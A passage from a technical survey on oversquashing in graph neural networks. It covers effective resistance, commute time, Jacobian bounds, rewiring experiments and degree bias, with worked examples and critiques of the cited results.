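| Ends of a three-edge path | 3 | 3 | 18 |

Within the clique graph, resistance and commute time rank the pairs identically, and the bridge stands out as a bottleneck in both even though its ends are neighbours. Across graphs, the two measures can disagree. The ends of the path have 15 times the resistance of two clique neighbours but about half the commute time, because the path has 3 edges and the clique graph has 91. Comparing raw commute times from different graphs is therefore misleading. The theorems below divide commute time by 2m, which gives the resistance.

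Even resistances are safest to compare within one graph. The ends of the path have a higher resistance between them than the pair across the cliques, yet without self-loops the entry S³(i, j), which bounds influence after three layers, is 1/4 for the path and only 1/900 for the cliques. The entry is smaller for the cliques because their nodes have many neighbours, and each neighbour gets a small share of the average.

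### Resistance as a sum over walks

The link to graph networks is Lemma 3.5 of Black and colleagues. On a connected graph that is not bipartite,

R(i, j) = Σ_k [ S^k(i, i)/d(i) + S^k(j, j)/d(j) − 2 S^k(i, j)/√(d(i)d(j)) ],

where k runs from 0 to infinity. The first two terms are return probabilities divided by degrees, since S^k(i, i) = P^k(i, i). The last term counts walks that cross from one node to the other, and S^k(i, j) is the quantity that limits the influence of j on i. A high resistance means that, over all walk lengths, returning far outweighs crossing.

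The proof starts from a formula for resistance in terms of the normalised Laplacian I − S. Let x be the vector with 1/√d(i) at i, −1/√d(j) at j and zeros elsewhere. Then R(i, j) = xᵀ(I − S)⁺x, where the pseudoinverse (I − S)⁺ inverts I − S on every eigenvector except the one with eigenvalue 0. An eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ_r contributes a factor 1/(1 − λ_r), which is the geometric series 1 + λ_r + λ_r² + …. The series converges because the graph is not bipartite, so no eigenvalue is −1. The excluded eigenvector has entries proportional to √d(v) and is orthogonal to x, so it adds nothing to xᵀS^k x. R(i, j) is therefore the sum of xᵀS^k x over all k ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives the three terms.

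The three-node path with self-loops makes this concrete. For its ends a and c, the bracket at step k equals (1/2)^k, so

R(a, c) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2,

as it should for two resistors in series. These are the same numbers as the differences between a and c in the table of repeated averaging at the start. A pair with high resistance is thus also a pair whose embeddings merge slowly.

The sum also splits into one part for each direction of the commute. Adding up [P^k(i, i) − P^k(j, i)]/d(i) over all k gives H(j, i)/(2m), and swapping i and j gives H(i, j)/(2m).

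### The bound by effective resistance

Black and colleagues consider layers of the form

h_i(new) = φ(h_i, Σ_u S(i, u) ψ(h_u)),

where the functions φ and ψ are learned. Suppose φ stretches small changes in its input by a factor of at most c₁, and ψ by at most c₂, with c₂ at least 1. A change at node j can reach the new embedding of i through i's old embedding or through its neighbours. Induction over the layers then gives

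‖∂h_i/∂x_j‖ ≤ (2c₁c₂)^k Σ_l S^l(i, j), with l from 0 to k.

Their Theorem 3.3 replaces the sum of crossing terms with the resistance. With d_min and d_max for the smaller and larger degree of the two nodes, and λ for the largest absolute eigenvalue of S other than 1, it states that

‖∂h_i/∂x_j‖ ≤ (2c₁c₂)^k (d_max/2) [ (2/d_min)(k + 1 + λ^(k+1)/(1 − λ)) − R(i, j) ].

The proof rearranges Lemma 3.5 to isolate the crossing terms up to length k. Their sum is ½√(d(i)d(j)) times (the return terms up to k + a remainder from longer walks − R(i, j)). Each return probability is at most 1, so summing over lengths 0 to k gives the k + 1 in the bound. The remainder is bounded in terms of λ.

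A higher resistance lowers the upper bound on influence, but the bound is very loose. In the clique graph with three layers, leaving out the common factor (2c₁c₂)³, the sums of crossing terms are about 0.0011 for the pair on opposite sides and 0.31 for the pair in one clique. The theorem's bounds for these pairs are 47 and 53, so a 276-fold difference shrinks to 11%. The bracket also grows with every layer, because the proof replaces return probabilities with 1 although they fall towards the stationary distribution. The theorem is most useful as a reason to look at resistance, since the matrix powers it comes from give a far better bound for any particular pair.

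Black and colleagues use the total resistance over all pairs of nodes to choose which edges to add to a graph, a remedy discussed in the next section. In *Mitigating Over-squashing without Rewiring*, Ribeiro, Souza and colleagues (2026) try to lower resistance without changing the graph. Their networks assign each node an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, and use these matrices to transform features as they cross an edge. They define a "sheaf effective resistance" that depends on the matrices and prove a version of Theorem 3.3 for it. On a graph of two nodes with two features each, rotating one node relative to the other by an angle θ gives a sheaf resistance of 1 + cos θ, which is zero for a half-turn.

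This theorem doesn't show that the rotations let more information through. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, and in a linear network that only averages and rotates, the rotations along a walk combine into one that depends only on the walk's two ends. The derivative therefore has size S^k(i, j) with or without them. The original bound still applies to these networks, and substituting the formula for sheaf resistance shows that the new bound is never tighter. Ribeiro and colleagues report higher accuracy at lower sheaf resistance on synthetic data, but the theorem doesn't explain that result.

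### The Jacobian obstruction

Di Giovanni and colleagues compare how strongly node i responds to node j with how strongly it responds to itself. They use layers of the form

h_i(new) = ReLU( W (α h_i + β Σ_u S(i, u) h_u) ).

Write h_i^(l) for the embedding of i after layer l of a k-layer network. For each layer l, let

J_l(i, j) = (1/d(i)) ∂h_i^(k)/∂h_i^(l) − (1/√(d(i)d(j))) ∂h_i^(k)/∂h_j^(l).

The Jacobian obstruction O(i, j) is the sum of the sizes ‖J_l(i, j)‖ over all layers from 0 to k. It is large if i remains much more sensitive to itself than to j. The symmetric obstruction Õ(i, j) adds J_l(j, i) to J_l(i, j) before taking the size.

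Both theorems use the equal-path assumption, that every path is active with probability ρ, and take expectations over the gates. Let s and ν be the largest and smallest singular values across all weight matrices.

- Theorem 5.3: if ν(α + β) = 1, then O(i, j) is at least (ρ/(νβ)) · H(j, i)/(2m), up to an error that vanishes exponentially with depth.
- Theorem 5.5: if s(α + β) ≤ 1, then Õ(i, j) is at most (ρ/(sβ)) · κ(i, j)/(2m). It is also at least ε(ρ/(νβ)) · κ(i, j)/(2m), up to a similar error, where ε depends on the graph and the weights but not on the pair.

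The hitting time in Theorem 5.3 is from the sender j to the receiver i. On the clique with a path attached, it is therefore harder to send information from the clique to the far end of the path than in the opposite direction.

The proof of Theorem 5.5 reuses the sum over walks. By the equal-path assumption, the expected derivative across t layers is ρ times M^t(i, j) times a product of weight matrices, where M = αI + βS. Each layer therefore contributes one term of a series like the one in Lemma 3.5, with M in place of S, so summing over layers amounts to summing over walk lengths. The bound on the weights keeps the series from growing.

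The proof also assumes α ≥ β, which the theorem leaves out. Under this condition, M has no negative eigenvalues, like a lazy walk. A standard GCN has α = 0 and doesn't meet the condition. On a triangle without self-loops, for example, any two nodes have resistance 2/3, but a linear GCN with identity weights has terms 1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8 and so on, whose absolute values add up to 2, three times the stated limit.

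The equal-path assumption is also stronger here than in the influence theorem of Xu and colleagues, where ρ cancels. The obstruction adds derivatives across one layer, two layers and so on, and the proof uses the same ρ for all of them. If the gates open independently, as in the earlier coin-flip example, long paths are active less often than short ones, so long walks count for less unless larger weights compensate.

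### Small obstruction without communication

How much long walks count turns out to matter a great deal. Take the clique graph, a very deep linear network with α = β, and weight matrices that are all the same multiple of the identity. The symmetric obstruction is then:

| Weights, as a share of the largest allowed | Same clique | Opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
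| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

At the largest allowed weights, the obstruction is exactly proportional to resistance and differs by a factor of seven between the two pairs. When the weights are half that size, the obstruction is almost equal for the two pairs. Theorem 5.5 still holds at these smaller weights, but ε is about 0.009, so the theorem's lower bound is less than 1% of its upper bound.

When the weights are zero, no information passes between nodes and each node's last embedding responds only to itself, yet the obstruction is at its smallest. A small obstruction therefore does not prove that nodes communicate well. The obstruction can be used to compare pairs of nodes within one network whose weights are near the limit, but not to compare different networks.

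### Why adding layers does not remove it

The limits in both theorems do not depend on depth, apart from errors that vanish. In the lazy case, each additional layer adds a non-negative term to the series, so the obstruction never falls as it approaches its limit. This is partly because the definition includes the last few layers, from which a signal cannot reach a distant node before the output, however many layers came before.

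By contrast, the relative influence of distant *input* features grows with depth. Under plain averaging on the clique graph, a non-bridge node's embedding after three layers is about 1% as sensitive to the input of a non-bridge node on the other side as to its own input. This rises to 17% after 20 layers and 73% after 100. By the time the distant input has a large effect, however, all the nodes on both sides have nearly the same influence, and the embeddings are oversmoothed.

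Vanishing gradients during training set another limit. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that if s(α + β) is below 1, the gradient of a quadratic loss with respect to a layer's weights shrinks exponentially with the number of layers after it. Theorem 5.5 applies only when s(α + β) is at most 1. Some depths may be great enough for two nodes to communicate without making gradients vanish. The researchers conjecture that each graph has a distance between nodes beyond which no depth meets both conditions.

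### Passing a label across a graph

The label-copying experiments described earlier also test these ideas. With five possible labels, guessing gives 20% accuracy. Di Giovanni and colleagues trained networks of width 64, with depth equal to the copying distance, on 5,000 graphs for 100 epochs and tested them on 500.

In the ring, the two nodes sit opposite each other, and the cross-links in the crossed ring do not shorten the distance between them. In the clique with a path, one node is in the clique and the other is at the far end of the path. The crossed ring was the easiest of the three graphs, and the clique with a path was the hardest. A network with the same number of layers could be perfectly accurate on one graph and no better than chance on another, so depth alone cannot explain the failures.

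To predict the order, Di Giovanni and colleagues give the value of S^r(i, j) for nodes at distance r, without self-loops:

- crossed ring: (3/2)^(−(r−1))
- ring: 2^(−(r−1))
- clique with a path: 2^(−(r−2)) / (r√(r−2))

The formula for the crossed ring cannot be right, because on any graph, S^r(i, j) is at most 2^(−(r−1)) for nodes at distance r. The Chebyshev polynomial T_r has leading coefficient 2^(r−1) and stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1. All eigenvalues of S lie in that interval, so no entry of T_r(S) can exceed 1. No walk shorter than r joins i and j, so lower powers of S are zero in position (i, j), and that entry of T_r(S) is 2^(r−1) S^r(i, j). The plain ring already reaches this bound on S^r(i, j).

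The table compares the formulas with a direct calculation at distance 10, on the assumption that the crosses join each intermediate node to both nodes one step further along.

| Graph | Formula for S^10 | Direct value | Direct value with self-loops | Resistance | Commute time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed ring | 0.026 | 0.0017 | 0.00014 | 3.0 | 216 |
| Ring | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.000034 | 5.0 | 200 |
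| Clique with a path | 0.00014 | 0.00015 | 0.0000036 | 9.2 | 830 |

Without self-loops, the crosses slightly reduce the influence. With the self-loops of a standard GCN, they increase it fourfold, because a walk on the crossed ring moves forward with probability 2/5 at most nodes, compared with 1/3 on the plain ring. Resistance also gives the observed order, but raw commute time does not, because the crosses increase the number of edges by a larger factor than they reduce the resistance.

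The experiment therefore supports resistance as a rough guide, but it tested only three families, and resistance is not the only quantity that ranks them correctly. Di Giovanni and colleagues also placed a signal at one node of real molecular and protein graphs and ran it through untrained networks. The signal travelled further on graphs with lower total resistance. Training problems cannot explain this result, but other differences between the graphs might.

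### How much depth a task requires

The results so far do not depend on the task. In *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?*, Di Giovanni, Rusch and colleagues (2023) study how much a task requires a network to combine two nodes' features, beyond responding to each. The nodes contribute separately to x_i + x_j, but the network must combine their features to compute x_i x_j. They measure this requirement by the function's mixing, which is the largest absolute value of its second derivative with respect to a feature of i and a feature of j. The sum has mixing 0 and the product has mixing 1.

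The capacity of a network is its depth k together with w, the largest singular value of its weights. If two nodes are r steps apart, their features need at least r/2 layers to mix, because information from both must reach a common node. Suppose r is even and a GCN has exactly r/2 layers and a smooth activation function whose first and second derivatives are at most 1. The mixing is then at most w^r S^r(i, j). Combined with the general limit on S^r(i, j), this means w must be at least 2 · (mixing/2)^(1/r) on any graph. For a fixed amount of mixing, this bound approaches 2 as r grows, so at long distances the weights must nearly double the features at every layer.

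The alternative is to keep w at or below 1 and add layers. For a GCN, Theorem 4.4 then requires

k ≥ κ(i, j)/4 + (m/√(d(i)d(j))) · [ mixing/g − (g + λ^(r−1))/(1 − λ₂) ],

where g is the square root of the largest degree in the graph divided by the smallest. If a task needs enough mixing, the depth must therefore grow with the commute time, which can be of order n³ on a graph with n nodes.

The condition "enough mixing" is hard to meet when the graph has a bottleneck, because the last term is then large and negative. For the pair on opposite sides of the clique graph, κ/4 is about 64, but the negative term is about −1,095. The right-hand side is positive only for tasks with mixing above about 107, and below that the theorem gives no minimum depth. The theorem proves that a network of a given depth cannot compute some functions, but those functions may be very different from the ones people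 want to learn.

### Tests on molecules

Di Giovanni, Rusch and colleagues tested the theory on the ZINC molecules, replacing the real features with artificial ones. In each molecule, two atoms received random numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and all the others received zero. The network had to output tanh(x + y). To vary the difficulty, they ranked each molecule's atom pairs by commute time and chose pairs at a given rank, which avoids the problem of comparing graphs with different numbers of edges. They tested GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and GatedGCN, the last of which learns how much information to pass along each edge.

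With 11 layers, enough for any two atoms' signals to meet, the error of all four rose with commute time. But this doesn't show that commute time matters more than distance. Molecules are close to trees, and on a tree resistance equals distance, so the rankings by commute time and by distance must have been very similar.

The depth test used pairs at the 80th percentile of commute time. These were at most 14 steps apart, so seven layers were enough for their signals to meet. Yet GatedGCN had its lowest error at 16 layers, and the other three at 32, the largest depth tested. This fits the idea that a walk needs extra time to get past bottlenecks. It also qualifies the earlier paper's conclusion, which Navuluru and colleagues repeat, that depth cannot repair a bottleneck. On these small graphs, adding depth helped considerably before vanishing gradients or oversmoothing cancelled the gain.

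A last experiment changed the target while keeping the pairs at the 80th percentile. The errors are relative to the average size of the target:

| Target | Range of x and y | Mixing | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | GatedGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x + y) | 0 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| exp(x + y) | 0 to 1 | 7.4 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| exp(x + y) | 0 to 1.5 | 20.1 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.014 |

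Every network did worse as the mixing rose. An ordinary two-layer network that received x and y directly learned all three targets about equally well, with relative errors near 0.0004, so the functions were not harder to fit. But the mixing values exaggerate the contrast, because multiplying a target by ten also multiplies its mixing by ten. Dividing each value by the average size of its target gives about 1.1, 2.5 and 3.7. The errors grew by factors of 2.3 to 12.5 from the first row to the last, so mixing predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

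## Where commute time and effective resistance mispredict

Effective resistance is an unreliable predictor of how well a graph neural network performs. The theorems on commute time suggest that two nodes with a high resistance between them communicate badly, and that adding edges to lower it should help. But GCNs can fail on graphs where every resistance is low, and on many large graphs the resistance between two nodes reflects little more than their degrees. When researchers added edges to real graphs, accuracy rose on some, fell on others and often barely changed.

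### A two-step task that gets harder while resistance stays at 2

Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Range Oversquashing*, describe a task called Two-Radius. A central node is joined to n sources and n targets. Each source has its own identifier and its own label, and each target must output the label of the source whose identifier matches its own. For n = 3, an example is:

```
source 1 (label 3) --+          +-- target 1: output 3
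source 2 (label 1) --+- centre -+-- target 2: output 1
source 3 (label 2) --+          +-- target 3: output 2
```

Every source is two steps from every target, so two layers are enough for a label to reach its target. The difficulty is storage, because the centre sends the same embedding to every target, and that embedding has to contain the whole matching of identifiers to labels. Recording one of the n! possible matchings takes log₂(n!) bits. For n = 200 that is about 1,245 bits, or 39 32-bit numbers. By contrast, Mishayev and colleagues prove that two numbers per node are enough to copy a label around a ring of any size. One number marks whether the label has arrived, and the other holds it.

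The graph is a star, so the resistance between any source and any target is 2 for every n. Mishayev and colleagues also consider k central nodes, each joined to all the sources and targets, which lowers the resistance to 2/k. But the central nodes start with the same features and have the same neighbours, so they all compute the same embedding and together store no more than one of them does. The spectrum does not reflect this limit either, since 1 − λ₂ equals 1 for all n and k, the largest value possible for a graph that is not complete.

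The bounds on derivatives shrink only modestly as n grows. The entry S²(i, j) for a target and a source is 1/(2n), so the bound falls by a factor of 20 between n = 10 and n = 200. Mishayev and colleagues note that the theorems predict exponential decay only as the distance or the number of layers grows, and both stay at two here.

A more basic problem is that a derivative measures how much a target's embedding responds to one source, not whether the embedding keeps 200 labels apart. If the centre averaged the labels, every target would respond to every source, but none could recover its own label. If every target instead had to output the largest label, the centre would need to store only eight bits, even though the graph and its commute times would be the same. No measure computed from the graph alone can therefore distinguish this task from the one where each target must recover its own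 label.

Mishayev and colleagues trained several networks with n between 10 and 200 and widths of 256 and 1,024. The message-passing networks became less accurate as n grew, although the GAT could still reach 90% at n = 200 with a wide embedding. A Set Transformer, which ignores the edges and lets every node attend to every other, scored 100% at all sizes. It reached 92% accuracy in fewer than 10 epochs, while the GAT needed more than 100. The GCN's gradients shrank only slightly as n grew, and its target embeddings did not become similar, so neither vanishing gradients nor oversmoothing explains its failure.

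Further experiments varied the resistance directly. With n = 100, a GCN did worse with several central nodes than with one, even though the additional nodes lower the resistance. Adding a virtual node, which is joined to all the others, lowers the resistance from 2 to 1. This helped at some sizes, but the GCN still failed at the larger ones. These tests are unusually clean because the sources, targets and task stay the same while the resistance falls.

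But limited storage is not the whole explanation. An embedding of 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each has about 26 times the capacity needed for n = 200, and the GAT did fairly well with the same single centre. Mishayev and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty is learning to pack a growing set of features into one vector without distorting them.

### Responding to a node without picking it out

A related task shows more directly that a node can be sensitive to its inputs without being able to store them all. In *GLSTM*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) attach N neighbours to a central node and give each a key and a value. A query node two steps from the centre holds one of the keys, and the centre must output the matching value. The query reaches the centre only in the second layer, after the centre has combined all N pairs into one vector. The graph is a tree, so the resistance between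 the centre and each neighbour is 1 regardless of N.

Even the largest GCN tested began to fail at eight neighbours. Beyond 16 neighbours, the centre became *more* sensitive to the neighbours' features, eventually returning to its initial sensitivity, but accuracy did not recover. The sensitivity to the matching neighbour divided by the sensitivity to the others was a better guide, falling to 1 just as the GCNs began to fail. A version of the mixing measure from the previous section also collapsed above eight neighbours. That measure depends on whether the query changes the centre's response to a neighbour, not just on whether the centre responds.

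The proposed network, gLSTM, gives each node a matrix as its memory. A neighbour with key k and value v adds the matrix v kᵀ to it. Multiplying the memory by a query q then gives the sum of the values v, each weighted by k · q. If the keys are orthogonal and have length 1, a query equal to one of them returns exactly that key's value. A memory of dimension d can hold d such keys, and in the experiments recall was perfect until N reached d, then declined gradually.

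### On large graphs, resistance can reduce to degree

Resistance has a different weakness on large, well-connected graphs. As von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2011), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, prove, on many such graphs

R(i, j) ≈ 1/d(i) + 1/d(j), and H(i, j)/(2m) ≈ 1/d(j).

In electrical terms, current leaves i through d(i) parallel edges with a combined resistance of 1/d(i), and it enters j in the same way. There are so many routes between the two sets of neighbours that the rest of the graph adds almost no resistance. A random walk from i mixes long before it reaches j, so its starting point no longer affects how long it takes to get there. The hitting time is then close to 2m/d(j), the average time between visits to j.

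The sum over walks in the previous section gives a short proof. Its zero-step term is 1/d(i) + 1/d(j). If i and j share no edge and the graph has no self-loops, the one-step term is zero. With x as defined there, the remaining terms add up to (Sx)ᵀ(I − S)⁺(Sx), which is at least zero and at most the squared length of Sx divided by 1 − λ₂. That squared length is at most (1/d(i) + 1/d(j))/d_min, where d_min is now the smallest degree in the graph. So

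0 ≤ R(i, j) − (1/d(i) + 1/d(j)) ≤ (1/d(i) + 1/d(j)) / ((1 − λ₂) d_min).

The approximation is therefore good if the smallest degree is large and the graph has no severe bottleneck. As a rule of thumb, von Luxburg and colleagues say that the smallest degree must grow with the number of nodes n, for example as log n or (log n)². In their simulations, about 1,000 nodes were often enough for a very close approximation.

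The two-community graph from the section on depth has 10,000 nodes, an average degree of 100 and 1 − λ₂ = 1/2. Its smallest degree is about 60, so the error is at most about 3%. Being in different communities raises the resistance between two nodes by only about 0.02%, while chance differences in degree change 1/d(i) by about 10%. Resistance is therefore almost useless for finding the communities, although two rounds of averaging reduce the classification error on the same graph from 46% to 8%. By commute time, every node's nearest neighbour is the node with the highest degree.

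A single-edge bottleneck is an exception to this result because all current between the two sides must cross that edge, which adds its full resistance of 1 however many routes there are on either side. For two ten-node cliques joined by a bridge, 1 − λ₂ is only 0.019. Between two nodes on opposite sides that are not endpoints of the bridge, the degree formula gives 0.22, the upper bound is 1.55 and the true resistance is 1.4. With 1,000 nodes in each clique, the degree formula gives 0.002, but the true resistance is still just above 1.

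### Sparse graphs keep some of their geometry

Cora has an average degree of about four, far too low for the degree approximation. In *Effective Resistances and Commute Times in Sparse Random Geometric Graphs*, Rupchin and Mucha (2026) study sparse graphs made by placing n points at random on a square whose opposite edges are joined and linking any two points closer than a radius r. The version of von Luxburg and colleagues' theorem that they quote requires nr³ to grow without limit, so the average degree must grow faster than the cube root of n.

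At a fixed average degree, the resistance was modeled as a combination of 1/d(i) + 1/d(j), the logarithm of the distance between the points, and two smaller corrections for the shape of the square. The logarithmic term is expected from diffusion in two dimensions. The formula was fitted on half of the graphs and tested on the other half. With 1,024 nodes and an average degree of 20, degrees alone explained 80% of the variation in resistance, and adding the geometric terms raised this to 96%.

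For two nodes of average degree, their fitted formula gives these resistances:

| Average degree | Degree formula | Points 0.1 apart | Points 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Distance matters more on the sparser graph. With an average degree of five, where the graph is close to breaking into disconnected pieces, even the full formula explained only about 20% of the variation. The fit hardly changed between 512 and 8,192 nodes, so at a fixed average degree the effect of geometry does not seem to weaken as the graph grows. These results are numerical, not proven, and cover only one kind of graph, but they suggest that resistance still reflects position to some extent on sparse graphs.

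### Bottlenecks in the graph and in the computation

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, argue that researchers use the word oversquashing for two different problems. A topological bottleneck is a feature of the graph, such as a bridge between two cliques, and people usually detect it with the spectral gap or a related measure. A computational bottleneck arises when a node has to combine too many messages, as the centre of a star does after a single layer. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica measure it by the size of the node's computation tree, which for a network of k layers is the number of walks of up to k steps that start at the node.

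Their main example is a square grid, which has no narrow passage but has computation trees that grow quickly. On a 10 × 10 grid, they found that a GCN's sensitivity fell as they added layers and that wider embeddings delayed the fall. Low sensitivity therefore does not mean that a graph has an obvious bottleneck.

The grid is not a clear-cut example, because the resistance between opposite corners grows logarithmically with the grid's size, not linearly as Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica state. It is about 3.0 on a 10 × 10 grid and 5.9 on a 100 × 100 grid, while the distance between them rises from 18 to 198. Large grids also have a bottleneck by the usual measures. Cutting a 100 × 100 grid down the middle gives a bottleneck ratio of 0.005, lower than the 0.011 for the two cliques joined by a bridge.

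The size of the computation tree also doesn't show how much a node has to store. On a large grid, about 1.4 million walks of up to ten steps start at a node, but they reach only 220 other nodes. Blayney and colleagues make a similar point about copying a label around a ring, where the computation tree at least doubles with every layer but only one node has anything to send.

Blayney and colleagues doubt that separating the two bottlenecks is helpful, because a bottleneck in the graph can affect a network only through the computation tree. They prefer to distinguish the resulting failures, in which a node either responds too weakly to distant features or cannot store enough of what it receives. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica reply that their own distinction is meant to clarify discussion, not to diagnose particular networks. They also object that Two-Radius contains a topological bottleneck.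 This objection holds when there is one central node, because removing it would disconnect the graph, but it is much weaker when there are many.

The distinction between weak response and limited storage seems more useful for choosing a remedy. Extra edges can help a signal arrive, but they also add branches to the computation tree, which may make a storage problem worse.

### The same edge can speed up oversmoothing

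Rewiring means changing a graph's edges before or during message passing. Existing methods choose the changes in different ways:

- GTR, the method of Black and colleagues, adds edges that reduce the total resistance over all pairs of nodes.
- FoSR adds edges that widen the spectral gap.
- SDRF, from Topping and colleagues, and BORF use curvature, a number for each edge that tends to be low where few short alternative routes exist. They add edges where it is low, and can remove edges where it is high.
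- EGP uses the edges of an expander in every second layer.
- DIGL builds a new graph from the scores of a diffusion such as personalised PageRank, keeping only the strongest links.

Adding a second bridge between the two cliques, joining two other nodes, lowers the resistance between the remaining nodes on opposite sides from 1.4 to 0.8. But it also doubles the spectral gap from 0.019 to 0.038, so averaging removes the difference between the two sides twice as fast. After 50 layers, about 15% of that difference is left, compared with 39% with one bridge. The second bridge helps if a node needs information from the other side, but hurts if the task is to tell which side a node is on, because the classifier relies on that difference.

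This trade-off follows from the sum over walks. A pattern whose eigenvalue is close to 1 fades slowly, so it contributes heavily to resistance, and rewiring lowers resistance largely by making such patterns fade faster. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica quote a theorem by Cai and Wang that points to the same link with oversmoothing, since the upper limit on how much Dirichlet energy survives each layer falls as the spectral gap widens.

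Choosing which edges to add by total resistance has a further problem on large graphs that meet von Luxburg and colleagues' conditions. Each resistance is close to 1/d(i) + 1/d(j), so the total depends almost entirely on the degrees. The edge that lowers the total most is then usually one between two low-degree nodes, whether or not it bypasses a bottleneck.

### Does rewiring raise accuracy?

If bottlenecks limit accuracy, removing them should raise it. The January 2026 paper *Position* reports a broad test of EGP, BORF and SDRF, with tuned settings and 2 to 64 layers. The table gives the best score at any depth. The first seven datasets are node-classification tasks with a GCN, and the last four are graph-classification tasks with a GIN. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for Peptides-func, which uses average precision. A dash means the method ran out of memory.

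| Dataset | No rewiring | EGP | BORF | SDRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| CiteSeer | 75.5 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| PubMed | 87.7 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Roman-Empire | 41.5 | 41.9 | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 55.7 | 57.6 | – | – |
| Photo | 86.0 | 77.9 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Computers | 77.7 | 81.3 | – | 76.1 |
| MUTAG | 88.2 | 91.1 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| ENZYMES | 60.6 | 50.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 |
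| PROTEINS | 66.5 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| Peptides-func | 60.7 | 42.9 | 59.7 | 56.7 |

No rewiring method helped consistently. The clearest gains were on PROTEINS, where BORF and SDRF added about six points, but SDRF lost ten points on ENZYMES. On the node-classification datasets, every method did best with two layers, so rewiring did not make deeper networks worthwhile.

The results at greater depth fit the argument about oversmoothing, since averaging over an expander mixes very quickly. With four layers on Cora, EGP scored 31.9%, compared with 74.3% for the plain GCN. With eight layers, it was worse than the plain GCN on all seven node-classification datasets. Training difficulties could also contribute to these results.

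*Position* also tests whether accuracy rises with curvature, using two definitions of curvature on ten datasets. No dataset showed a statistically significant positive relationship under both definitions. The paper suggests that many tasks need only nearby information, and that bottlenecks often separate groups with different labels, so sending more information across them would not help. This is plausible for citation networks, but the experiments don't establish it. The experiments also test the commute-time account only indirectly, because none of the three methods chooses edges by resistance.

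Saber and Salehi-Abari do include GTR, along with FoSR, SDRF, BORF and DIGL. They compare each graph with its own rewired version, so differences between graphs cannot explain their results. Their measure starts from the normalised walk counts described earlier. For every pair of nodes, they fit an exponential curve to one node's share of the influence on the other as the number of layers rises from the graph's diameter D to 2D − 1. They count the pair as oversquashed if the share falls.

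By this measure, most graph-classification datasets suffer from oversquashing, and rewiring reduces it. DIGL reduced it most, but the reductions from FoSR and BORF were more closely associated with better accuracy. Most node-classification datasets had little oversquashing to begin with, and rewiring often increased it. On these datasets, changes in accuracy were unrelated to changes in the measure. Saber and Salehi-Abari conclude that rewiring is most useful when oversquashing is substantial and the method corrects it moderately.

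The design of their comparison is sound, but the measure has a serious weakness. It may track the speed of mixing more closely than the loss of distant information. Influence shares settle to fixed values as layers are added, so the share of a nearby node tends to fall towards its limit while that of a distant node rises. The two cliques joined by a bridge have a diameter of three. Between three and four layers, the influence share of a non-bridge node on another in the same clique falls from 9.8% to 9.7%. For two non-bridge nodes on opposite sides, it rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The measure therefore counts the well-connected pair as weakly oversquashed, but not the pair separated by the bottleneck.

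Extra connections may work better if they keep near and distant nodes separate. In gLSTM, layer l takes in only the nodes exactly l steps away, so each layer uses a different set of edges. On a version of Peptides-func, its average precision was 0.725, compared with 0.686 for a GCN. When Blayney and colleagues used the ordinary edges in every layer instead, gLSTM's precision fell to 0.603. Much of its advantage on this task therefore depends on how it reaches distant nodes, not on its larger memory alone.

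## Using random walks to predict which nodes are misclassified

A GNN can classify most well-connected nodes in a graph correctly and still misclassify many of the others. Researchers have used three random-walk statistics to try to predict which nodes it misclassifies: how widely a walk from a node spreads, how often walks end at a node, and how much resistance separates a node from the rest of the graph. All three are closely related to degree, which can be read directly from the graph, so a walk statistic is worth computing only if it predicts errors that degree does not.

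### Degree bias and colliding walks

GNNs tend to make more errors on nodes with few neighbours, a pattern called degree bias. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports it on Cora and CiteSeer, even for models designed to withstand altered inputs. *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025) reports it for a graph transformer on the Photo and Computers datasets, which link products that people often buy together.

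Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, surveyed 38 papers and found 11 explanations for degree bias, some of them contradictory. For example, some papers attribute it to the tighter clustering of high-degree nodes' embeddings, but according to another, those embeddings vary more.

Their own analysis uses the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent k-step walks from node i end at the same node:

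α_k(i) = Σ_j P^k(i, j)².

This is the same sum that gave the share of noise variance remaining in the two-community model, and it is low when the walk spreads widely.

To turn this into a statement about errors, Subramonian and colleagues fix the graph and the labels and draw each node's features independently from a distribution for its class. Let the margin of a node be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for some wrong class. If the margin has mean μ > 0 and variance v, Cantelli's inequality gives

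chance that the network prefers the wrong class ≤ 1/(1 + μ²/v).

This is true of any classifier. The walk enters through v. Take a linear network that adds up the results of 0, 1, …, L rounds of averaging with P, each with its own weights, and suppose that no single node's features contribute a variance above V. Because the features are independent, the k-step term has variance at most Vα_k(i). The variance of a sum of L + 1 terms is at most L + 1 times the sum of their variances, so

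μ²/v ≥ μ² / (V(L + 1) Σ_k α_k(i)).

The limit on the error rate is therefore lower when the total collision probability is lower or μ is larger. A node has a larger μ if walks from it tend to end at nodes whose features point to its own class.

### One layer worked by hand

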